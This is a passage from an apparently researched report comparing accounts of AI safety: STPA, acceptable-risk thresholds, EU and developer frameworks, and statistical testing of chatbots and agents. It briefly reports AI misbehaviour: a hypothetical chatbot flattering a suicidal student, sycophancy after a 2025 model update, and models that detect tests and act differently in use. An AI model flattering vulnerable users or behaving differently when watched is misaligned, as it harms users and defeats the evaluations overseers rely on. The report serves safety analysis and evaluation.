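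Suppose a student talks to the chatbot every night after a break-up. In the first week she writes that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. The model gives her a crisis line and suggests calling a friend, as its instructions require. She finds this cold and never says anything so direct again. To protect privacy, the company designed the chatbot's memory to discard anything about health, so later conversations start with no record of that night.

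Two months later the student writes that she has given away her plants and finally feels calm. The model congratulates her. The filter checks each message separately for explicit mentions of suicide and finds none. She gives the reply a thumbs-up, and that night she attempts suicide. At the time, the product team's dashboard shows satisfaction rising and crisis messages becoming rarer, which the team takes to mean that users are doing better. The executives see the same figures, and the regulator has had no complaints.

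The memory, the model, the filter and the dashboard all worked as specified. But the model treated her as recovering, and so in effect did the product team, because neither got the feedback that would have corrected the mistake. The company could keep a warning in the chatbot's memory, review whole histories instead of single messages, or stop counting a drop in crisis messages as progress.

A warning in the memory might have prevented the loss by itself. If so, the loss didn't have a diffuse cause, even though no part had failed. The warning would also make H4 worse, because the company would be storing a sensitive disclosure. STPA can't settle how much privacy to give up for protection, but an analyst who worked through this scenario would raise the conflict with the company before launch.

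### Google and losses that must never happen

Google's reliability engineers have long used *error budgets*, which are permitted amounts of failure. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that error budgets worked well for relatively simple web services. Google's products now also risk losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and data loss, and the error budget for these is zero. They say Google's engineers have therefore adopted STAMP. On its page about STAMP, Google more cautiously says it is "exploring" the method.

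Their main example is an incident from 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer automatically cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The unsafe control action is cutting a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated and applied its cuts. They understood less well how it measured a service's usage, which depended on several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic.

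In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and calculated a new quota from it. The system delayed the quota cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that the cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

The article lists four things a controller needs, which Leveson adapted from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. Google's staff had weeks to stop the cut, but they couldn't observe that it was coming. The system was in a hazardous state throughout, and an engineer looking for the hazard would have had a much better chance of catching it than one waiting for something to break.

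Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that a typical analysis takes a few engineer-weeks, and that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems have found hundreds of scenarios that the company could address before they caused an outage. This is good evidence that STPA is practical for large software systems, but weaker evidence that it achieves zero losses, because the article gives no before-and-after outage rates and its main example is an outage, not a privacy breach or lost data. The analysts may also have benefited from hindsight about the rightsizer.

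### STPA on AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is the most direct test of STPA on AI. It analyses a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each case, it presents three control diagrams, covering both development and use.

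The four steps carried over with few changes. Rismani and colleagues had to widen the list of losses beyond death and damage to include privacy, autonomy and creativity. They also found that the order of control depends on how people use a system. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it controls them if their hospital requires them to act on it. The same model could be much more dangerous in the second case.

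A common problem was missing feedback between teams. The people who train a model often use data that another group collected, and have no way to raise problems with that group. Tests of the finished model might detect the effects but wouldn't show which teams needed to talk to each other.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the results of STPA, that the work takes time and expertise, and that a poor analysis could give false reassurance. STPA also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly fits joint decisions and social influence. That is a problem for teams of AI agents, where it can be unclear which of several equal agents is responsible. The study doesn't compare STPA with another method or measure whether harm fell, so it shows that analysts can use STPA on AI but not that doing so makes AI safer.

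*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that developers of machine learning products rarely look for hazards in advance. It proposes that language models do part of the work of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with people overseeing the critical steps.

Governments seem to have similar gaps. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, interviewed twelve Dutch officials who use or supervise machine learning. The officials worried about complicated organisations, weak safety cultures, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and complex systems. One interview included a case with no obvious broken part, in which a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions. The agencies involved didn't discover until they all met that one of them had been interpreting the data differently from the agency that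 supplied it.

Delfos and colleagues also found that the officials had largely left out explicit safety goals and constraints, ways of dealing with problems such as bias at their source in society, who controls whom, and how systems drift towards higher risk. Some officials regarded citizens as controllers who could keep the government in check if it told them how it used algorithms. Delfos and colleagues call this unrealistic, because citizens don't know the risks, don't understand the systems and have little power to intervene.

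The interviewers had asked broadly about risks, so an official who didn't mention safety constraints may still use them at work. Delfos and colleagues also sorted the answers using Leveson's concepts, which made the answers likely to fit her theory. But their point about citizens is sound, and it applies to chatbot users too. Thongbue Wongbandue could have closed the chat at any time, but he was mistaken about what he was talking to.

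### Whether a general-purpose model can be safe

Roel Dobbe, who worked on both of these studies, takes the argument furthest in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before. He objects that the report's glossary defines a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, leaving out the users, and defines safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs. He argues that the report wrongly equates a model's reliability with safety.

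Like Leveson, he holds that neither guarantees the other. An accurate face recognition system can help a government persecute people. Pilots can fly safely despite a wrong weather forecast because they get updated measurements. He concludes that a model cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer simpler models built for the purpose.

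The first conclusion follows from Dobbe's argument, but the second is too strong. If safety depends on the whole system, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe system, just as an unreliable forecast is. But a developer can't certify the model once for every use. Dobbe argues more convincingly that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to analyse, and that nobody fully understands how they work. He also acknowledges that the report recommends system safety methods, though not in its summary.

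### Whether STAMP is another search for causes

Hollnagel and colleagues reasonably class STAMP with the models that look for causes. Leveson and Thomas say that STAMP includes all the causes in older models and adds more, and Leveson thinks that every accident investigation should look for causes. But the causes in STAMP need not include a malfunction, so the white paper's main criticism of such models doesn't apply to it.

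Leveson and Hollnagel disagree more seriously about his warning against restricting how people work. Leveson answers that variation matters for safety only when it goes outside safe boundaries, and that designers should leave people free to adapt within them. Her example is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers out. A Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to shut out his captain before deliberately crashing the aircraft. Leveson still thinks locking the door is right, because attacks are the more likely danger and crews now have override codes. Her defence is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which danger is more likely.

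### Losses that nobody names

An analyst using STPA works backwards from a list of losses, and can easily miss harm that isn't on it. In their storyboard study, for example, Rismani and colleagues identified the hazard that a video might spread false and harmful information, and linked it to lower quality and a damaged reputation. None of the six losses on their list is harm to the viewers misled by such a video.

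Leveson and Thomas allow any stakeholder to name any loss, and they expect analysts to revise their work as they go. Rismani and colleagues recommend using published lists of AI harms and consulting the communities affected. These safeguards are useful, but Leveson and Thomas also accept that management may define the losses, and a company has little reason to include harms its customers don't notice. For example, people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to ask for protection from it. If the company publishes its list of losses, outsiders can at least see what is missing.

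### What a developer cannot control

A chatbot company doesn't control a user's family, local health service or state of mind. Leveson and Thomas deal with such limits by drawing the system's boundary around what its designers can influence. The company can't ensure that the student recovers, but it can keep the product from congratulating her on signs of danger. A regulator or legislator may be able to act on what the company can't influence.

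This works only if somebody at the higher level has the power to act. The Dutch parliament made the country's data protection authority its "algorithm watchdog", but Delfos and colleagues note that it didn't extend the authority's legal mandate. Control can also be missing at the lowest level. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose a model's data and design but don't control what it learns. Developers can still restrict what the model is allowed to do, as when a separate controller holds the delivery robot to a harmless speed. Such restrictions are much harder to apply to conversation, because the dangerous action and the helpful one are both sentences.

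### How much risk is left

Even after the company has dealt with every scenario on its list, it doesn't know how likely the next loss is. Leveson finds this acceptable. She calls the accuracy of calculated risks for complex systems controversial, and Leveson and Thomas add that software and people don't fail at random in the way such calculations assume. According to Delfos and colleagues, she holds that engineers should fix hard-to-quantify factors before trying to measure them.

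This is good advice during design, when a precise-looking number can distract people from an obvious flaw, but it is less helpful once millions of people are using the product. STPA lets a company rank its findings by the losses they could lead to, but not by how often they will happen. The company could add a warning to the chatbot's memory, but it would have to count such suicide attempts to find out whether the warning prevented one in ten of them or nine in ten.

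## Safety as keeping risk below an accepted threshold

Suppose the company did count, and found that each year users still made 40 suicide attempts after the chatbot had missed a warning sign. Even if its engineers had no more improvements to suggest, somebody would have to decide whether to keep running the product. STPA has no rule for that decision, but the acceptable-risk account does, because it defines safety by how much risk remains.

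Under this definition, a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) calls this a dominant definition in safety science, especially in industry. The same idea underlies the standards for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on electronic safeguards working correctly. These standards include IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars.

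Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses rather than freedom from unacceptable risk. By her definition, a death that stakeholders have called unacceptable counts against a system however rare such deaths are, whereas the acceptable-risk account allows deaths in a safe system if they happen seldom enough. On the acceptable-risk account, a system can also be unsafe without ever having hurt anyone, such as a chemical plant that has a one in ten chance of exploding each year and gets through 20 years by luck. Leveson would call that plant unsafe too, but because nobody had controlled the hazard, and she could say so without knowing the probability.

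### Limits on the risk of death

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in special circumstances, and treats broadly acceptable risks as insignificant. Between these are risks that people tolerate for the sake of a benefit, provided that the operator keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

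The table gives the regulator's figures for the boundaries. It also includes a rule from American aviation that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites as a contrast with AI.

| What the figure applies to | Figure |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Risk of death imposed on a member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year |
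| Anyone's risk of death, broadly acceptable below this | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| A failure that stops an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, upper limit | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". British construction workers, for example, died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. But even the service sector's rate, 1 in 388,565, was above the broadly acceptable level, so the ALARP test matters more for most employers.

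HSE, the regulator, wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn it. The guidance reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Cost is a good enough answer to the second question only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It mentions a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit, or £16.5 million per death prevented.

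If this test applied to chatbots, a company couldn't stop improving its product just because it had met the limit. Suppose keeping a warning in the chatbot's memory would prevent two deaths and cost £500,000 each year. Preventing those deaths would be valued at £3.3 million a year, so the company would have to do it.

HSE gets this result by combining three criteria that it considers inadequate alone. An upper limit on risk protects everyone equally, but can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem, but doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and might oblige a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as one that makes medicines.

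The regulator also expects operators to control every significant hazard at least as well as good practice requires, even when they estimate that the risk is low. British practice is therefore closer to Leveson's approach than the two definitions suggest.

### From a limit to a safeguard

Engineers have to turn a risk limit for the whole system into requirements for its safeguards. IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* for this. At level 1, a safeguard that is seldom needed must fail less than one time in 10 when it is needed. The limit is one in 100 for level 2, one in 1,000 for level 3 and one in 10,000 for level 4.

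Suppose a pressure vessel would burst and kill someone once in 10 years without an automatic shut-off, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The shut-off then has to fail less than one time in 1,000, so the engineers need level 3.

In Yang's test of safeguards for AI agents, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, just too many for level 1. A judge paired with a list of rules missed 1.3%, which would meet level 1 but not level 2. The comparison is loose, because AI judges are in constant use and the standard also covers how engineers develop a safeguard, but it roughly shows how far these safeguards are from what a chemical plant might need.

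### Large accidents

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes one accident that kills 50 people equivalent to 50 accidents that kill one person each. Many people think the single large accident is worse, and regulators often limit large accidents separately. They use an *FN-curve*, which shows, for each number *N*, how often accidents kill *N* or more people.

The British limit for accidents that kill 50 or more is one point on such a curve. In its chemical-site guidance, HSE extends it with a slope of −1, which gives

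F(*N*) ≤ 1/(100 × *N*) per year

where F(*N*) is the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. With *N* = 50 the limit is one in 5,000 a year, and with *N* = 500 it is one in 50,000. An accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. A slope of −2 would require it to be a hundred times as rare, or one in 500,000 a year.

Experts disagree about whether to penalise large accidents more heavily than their death tolls imply. The guidance cites research that questions this and favours judging a site by its expected number of deaths. One argument against the heavier penalty is that money spent on preventing one large accident might save more lives if spent on preventing many small ones. But a large accident can also destroy the hospitals and emergency services that would have helped the survivors, so its harm may grow faster than the number of deaths.

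### A billion conversations a week

The limits in the first table use different units. Some are set per person per year, one per site per year and one per flight hour. For a product as widely used as a chatbot, the choice of unit can determine whether it counts as safe.

Suppose that a chatbot causes one serious harm per million conversations. This sounds very safe, but at a billion conversations a week it causes

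1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

serious harms a week, or 52,000 a year. If 500 million people share the conversations equally, each person has about 104 a year. Each then runs a yearly risk of 104 in a million, or about 1 in 9,600.

The next table compares these results with three limits. The limit per person is the British one for the public. For simplicity, every serious harm counts as a death under this limit. The other two limits are hypothetical.

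| Type of limit | Limit | This chatbot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per use | 1 in 100,000 conversations | 1 in 1,000,000 | Safe |
| Per person | 1 in 10,000 a year | About 1 in 9,600 a year | Narrowly unsafe |
| In total | 5,000 harms a year | 52,000 a year | Unsafe |

Growth affects these results differently. If the company gains users who behave like the existing ones, the total rises but the risk per person doesn't. If existing users start talking to the chatbot twice as often, both the total and the risk per person double. The rate per conversation stays the same in both cases. A company could cut that rate to a tenth and still cause twice as much harm if use grew twentyfold.

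A limit on risk per use is good for comparing designs, or driverless cars with human drivers. It is a poor measure of the risk to someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, and a limit per person would protect them better. A government that has to pay for treating injured users would probably care most about the total risk across all users.

Limits on the total have two weaknesses, however. A company could meet such a limit by splitting in half, so the limit would have to cover the whole industry. Limits on the total also ignore benefits, which tend to grow with use. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, for example by powering life-support machines. A chatbot that seriously harms 52,000 people a year might prevent more harm than it causes, although the company would need evidence that it does.

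### What an average hides

From 1994 to 1999, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1,510,000 chance per year of dying from a gas-related fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. That risk is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement, and says that such concerns in effect override the low average risk.

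The chatbot's 52,000 harms might similarly all fall on the 1% of users who are most isolated or unwell. Those 5 million people would then each have a risk of about 1 in 96 a year, although the average for all users would still be 1 in 9,600. The company would have to estimate the risk for vulnerable users separately to find this out. That would be difficult for the company whose chatbot did not retain the student's first mention of suicide, because it had chosen to discard everything users said about their health.

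Averages can also hide the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Compare a product that kills 1,000 people every year, one at a time, with a product that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Both have 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the second will probably kill nobody for decades. The FN-curve for chemical sites, if extrapolated to 10 million deaths, would allow such an accident only once in a billion years. The curve isn't meant for this use, and HSE warns that its criteria may not even suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Still, a limit that accounts for the size of accidents at least makes somebody consider the catastrophe, which a yearly count of deaths doesn't.

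### Uncertainty as part of risk

All these calculations need an estimated probability. Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has long argued that risk involves more than this estimate. Aven (2016) reviewed the foundations of the field, focusing especially on decisions under deep uncertainty. Aven (2023), in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk*, reports that several recent frameworks make uncertainty a main component of risk.

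A probability expresses what an assessor knows, which may be very little. Suppose two chatbots each have an estimated rate of one serious harm per million conversations. One estimate comes from five years of hospital records, and the other is an expert's guess about a product that launched last month. Severity times likelihood is the same for both, but a regulator would be foolish to treat them alike, because the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The assumptions behind an estimate can also be wrong in ways that aren't visible in the number, for example if the expert assumed that only adults would use the product.

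*Contributions to risk management*, a thesis from the same university, applies this to offshore oil wells. An existing method evaluated the risk of leaks from their probability and consequences, so that companies could justify cheaper designs than the rules prescribed. The thesis proposes also telling decision-makers how uncertain the result is, how good the underlying knowledge is, and how great the risk is that the assumptions won't hold.

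In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, the safety researcher Habli (2024) takes a similar view of AI. He denies that risk is "an objective truth to be discovered and calculated", because it depends on factors such as the quality of the training data and how people will use a tool. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models, because their developers often avoid specifying a purpose and the companies that build products on them often can't examine the model or its training data.

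This approach partly answers Leveson's complaint that calculated risks for complex software are unreliable. Aven can agree that such an estimate is weak and treat the weakness as a reason for caution, without giving up on estimates. But the weakness of knowledge has no natural unit of measurement. Two assessors may disagree about how weak the evidence is, and a limit is hard to enforce if a company can dispute that. A regulator could set a stricter limit for products with little history and relax it as evidence comes in.

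Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, goes further and says that risk science is highly relevant to all three numbered accounts. He observes that the literature on them contains little about risk, and argues that people need the concepts of risk science to understand the accounts, judge when each is suitable and apply them.

Examples that support him are easy to find. A Safety-I team with a hundred known faults has to choose which to fix first. A hospital that follows Safety-II has to decide which shortcuts to discourage. An STPA analyst has to decide how much control of a hazard is enough, since a control can create its own danger, as a locked cockpit door does. To choose well, they all need some idea of how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much they know about it. But they don't have to express that idea as a number,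 and they can't use risk science to decide which harms to worry about in the first place.

### Which harms enter the sum

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened as AI has developed. They borrow the term *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once referred to deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It now also includes milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work and online.

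Traditional safety science is mainly concerned with harm to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health means physical injury or severe psychological injury. Fearnley and Habli find that discussions of AI safety have added two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence. These discussions also include milder harms, such as anxiety, loneliness and low mood. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

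Critics of this trend think it makes the word "safety" useless. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that safety had come to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. A vague word can also help companies present a more capable model as a safer one.

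There is also a good case for the wider meaning. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the government to define AI safety broadly because AI was already causing many kinds of harm. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting both. Fearnley and Habli note that a field's boundaries also influence which risks get priority and where funding goes. If sycophancy isn't classed as a safety problem, for example, a company's safety team may never test for it.

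Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall, but they think a broader meaning encourages people to look at how different harms interact and to say exactly which ones they mean. Habli had earlier recommended that AI safety be "expansive and specific", covering many harms while keeping engineers' existing specialist methods for physical and psychological ones.

How much the concept of safety has crept depends partly on the definition one starts from. Leveson lets stakeholders name any loss they want to avoid, so adding a new kind of loss doesn't change what safety means under her definition. Extinction is also a strange example of a new kind of harm, because it consists of deaths. Fearnley and Habli rightly note that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. But the risk that AI might kill everyone fits the traditional definition, and differs from older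 risks mainly in its scale and in how little anyone knows about its probability.

A wider meaning causes a problem for the acceptable-risk account, because the account needs a way to add up harms. Suppose the chatbot also slightly damages a friendship in one conversation out of 100, or 10 million times a week. If each small harm counts for a ten-thousandth of a serious harm, together they equal the 1,000 serious harms. If each counts for a thousandth, they outweigh the serious harms ten to one, and if each counts for a hundred-thousandth, they add up to only a tenth as much.

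Nobody has a good way to choose between these weights. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm would avoid most of the problem. It would also stop a company from offsetting additional suicides by flattering people less. The company would still have to decide how many damaged friendships are too many, but it wouldn't have to estimate how many of them are as bad as one death.

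### Thresholds for AI models

The European Union has written a version of the acceptable-risk account into its rules for AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It concerns *systemic risks*, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. A company that signs the code agrees to do the following:

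1. For each systemic risk, define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing a safety margin.
4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the company has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

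The safety margin is close to what Aven recommends. It must account for tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, later improvements to the model, and people getting around the safeguards. The company must also tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

But the code sets no limit equivalent to one in 10,000 a year. In American aviation, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, whereas the code lets each company set its own limit and estimate its risk in a single word such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust them to suit a launch. This helps, but a company could still raise its own limit by updating its framework, as long as it recorded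 what it changed and why.

Developers' own frameworks are further from the traditional account. According to Ziosi and colleagues, whose review cites frameworks from 2025, most rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, such as in helping people make biological weapons or automating AI research, that trigger a response. Under Meta's framework, reaching a threshold would halt development or release, while Anthropic and OpenAI linked each threshold to a set of safety and security measures. The frameworks often had no safety margin. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes that companies typically estimate only a model's capabilities, not the actual risks.

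Capability is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out who has access and what they want to do. Two models could be equally capable in virology, with one open to 200 vetted scientists and the other to 100 million anonymous users. Both would fall on the same side of a capability threshold, though their risks would be very different.

One reason for using capability thresholds is that developers can measure a model's abilities before releasing it, when there is no record of how often people misuse it. An estimated probability for a catastrophe that has never happened might be little better than a guess.

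Researchers have started to connect capabilities to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks a cyberattack into steps, estimates how the attack would go without AI, and uses benchmark results to work out how much AI changes each step. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cybersecurity risk. METR (2025), which evaluates advanced AI models, wrote framework text based partly on the EU code and a Californian law. Under this text, companies also check whether their safeguards match the measured level of risk.

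Capability thresholds are least useful for harms that come from ordinary use. Ziosi and colleagues say they are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Sycophancy is probably another such risk, because a model can flatter people without having any dangerous capability.

Many developers also judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. AI developers, however, choose different baselines, including their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases could all pass and still multiply the risk by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could build up this way without anyone noticing.

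They list two further problems with deciding whether a model's total risk is acceptable. Developers' frameworks mostly consider risks one at a time, and nobody has agreed on how to combine an economic loss from cyberattacks with a loss of privacy or public trust. It's also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some industries let a company offset a higher risk in one place with a lower one elsewhere. That may be reasonable if the same people bear both risks, but it is much harder to defend if, for example, businesses suffer fewer cyberattacks while vulnerable users suffer more harm.

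Ziosi and colleagues class the inconsistent use of thresholds across companies as a failure to implement what people already agree on, rather than an unsolved scientific problem. Regulators could therefore address it now, for instance by requiring every company to state its thresholds in the same units.

### Accepting a risk for other people

The British limit for workers is ten times as high as the limit for the public. The regulator says society imposes risk on the public "in the wider interest", whereas workers are paid and can usually find out about the danger. In an earlier document on nuclear power, HSE explains that limits also differ between industries, partly because people accept some hazards more readily than others. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to consider who bears the risk, whether they had a choice and what they get in return.

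Chatbot users benefit from the product, but many of them don't know the risks they are accepting. Thongbue Wongbandue could not have weighed the risk of going to meet the chatbot Big sis Billie, because he thought it was a real woman. Other people bear risks from AI products they never use, such as the customers of a hospital supplier that criminals attack with an AI's help. They have no contract with the developer and may never learn that AI was involved.

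Habli says we have to ask to whom a risk is unacceptable, and "given what else". He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in the decision and to see how the benefits and risks are distributed. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that include the public and other interested groups.

The British limit for large accidents has at least some basis of this kind. It comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable. The residents didn't make that decision, but they could vote against the politicians who did.

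The EU code requires much less. A company has to say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead and, if so, how. It could comply by stating that they don't. In that case, the company that profits from a model also decides how much risk everyone else should accept, which is a conflict of interest even if its staff are careful and honest.

A government could take over part of the decision by setting an upper limit on the risk to any person and leaving companies to show that, below that limit, they had taken every reasonable measure to reduce the risk further. Officials would need to know a great deal about the products to choose a sensible limit. They would also have no authority to accept a risk for people in other countries, and the catastrophes that developers' capability thresholds are meant to prevent could easily cross borders.

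## What evidence can show about a deployed system

A government could limit each person's risk of death from a chatbot to 1 in 10,000 a year, but the limit would achieve little if nobody could tell whether the company was meeting it. Each account of safety requires a different kind of observation, and each kind leaves some questions unanswered.

| Account | What somebody has to observe | What stays unknown |
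|---|---|---|
| Safety-I | Faults found, fixed and not returning | Faults that nobody has found |
| Safety-II | Success as conditions vary | Conditions that nobody has tried |
| Safety-III | Constraints holding and controls working | Losses that nobody has listed |
| Acceptable risk | Losses and exposure, which together give a rate | Whether the rate will last |

Evidence for Safety-I is the easiest to collect but hard to interpret, because a long list of repairs could mean a careful team or a bad product. Two teams that search separately can estimate how many faults remain. If one team finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 10 in common, the second team found a quarter of the first team's faults. If its 30 faults are also a quarter of all the faults, there are 120 in total. The teams have found 60 of them, so 60 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy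 faults.

Under Safety-III, the evidence available depends largely on whether a separate program enforces the constraint or the model has learned it. If a separate program refuses every request by an agent to delete files, an engineer can inspect that program. Pan and colleagues recommend a gate of this kind that the agent can't switch off, and records of how many unsafe actions the gate intercepted before they had any effect. A chatbot's rule against claiming to be human is a learned constraint. One violation proves that the rule doesn't always hold. To show that violations are rare, the company has to count them, as it would under the acceptable-risk account.

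### Three million clean trials

If a company tests a chatbot in *n* conversations and sees no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero, but the company can work out how high it could plausibly be.

If each conversation has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

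(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials the limit is one in 1,000, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, showing the same thing takes about 4.7 million trials in total. The true rate could be far below the limit.

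At a billion conversations a week, users have three million in about half an hour, but a person who spent one minute judging each would need about 25 working years. The company would probably have another model judge them instead. If that model misses half of all failures, finding none in three million conversations shows only that the failure rate is below two in a million.

Even one in a million may be too weak a standard, since it allows 52,000 serious harms a year at that level of use. Some limits are too strict to confirm by testing. To show that an aircraft has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, its maker would need three billion flight hours without one, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely heavily on analysis of the design, but AI developers can't yet analyse a trained model nearly as well.

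### When clean trials stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the whole system stays the same, including the model, its tools and any documents it searches. A company that updated its chatbot every month might need another three million trials each month, unless it could show that the update did not affect the failure in question. Within days, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made earlier evidence about sycophancy obsolete.

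The mix of users also changes. If teenagers took part in 1% of the three million trials, the company has 30,000 clean trials with teenagers, and the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is one in 10,000. A rate measured on ordinary users doesn't apply to attackers, because they look for inputs that fail. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in use.

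Trials are often less independent than they look. Testers could write 3,000 scenarios and reword each one 1,000 times to get three million trials. If the versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the three million trials may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent ones, which puts the limit on the failure rate near one in 1,000.

To count harm that builds up over months, a company would have to treat each user's whole history, rather than each conversation, as a single trial. The student who stopped mentioning suicide after her first week had many conversations that would each have passed a review. The company would need 3,000 histories without such harm to show that it affects fewer than one user in 1,000, and it would probably have replaced the model by the time it had six months of each history.

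Testing for Safety-II requires many more trials. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, and 3,000 failure-free trials of each combination would total more than three billion. Pan and colleagues suggest experimental designs that spread a limited number of tests across the combinations. These designs are good for finding out which conditions matter, but they don't establish a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each combination.

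### Forecasting failures before they happen

Testers can learn faster by actively looking for failures. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of *accelerated testing*, an idea borrowed from laboratory tests that wear machines out quickly. Testers can run more tasks, give the system harder inputs such as attacks or planted errors, or worsen its operating conditions, for example by making tools fail.

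Testers can convert a failure rate measured under stress into the rate in use if they know how often the stress occurs. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100 when a certain tool is down, and the tool is down for one task in 10,000, then this route accounts for one dangerous mistake per million tasks. A few thousand trials with the tool switched off would be enough to estimate that rate, whereas ordinary testing would take millions. The calculation covers only the routes to failure that testers thought of.

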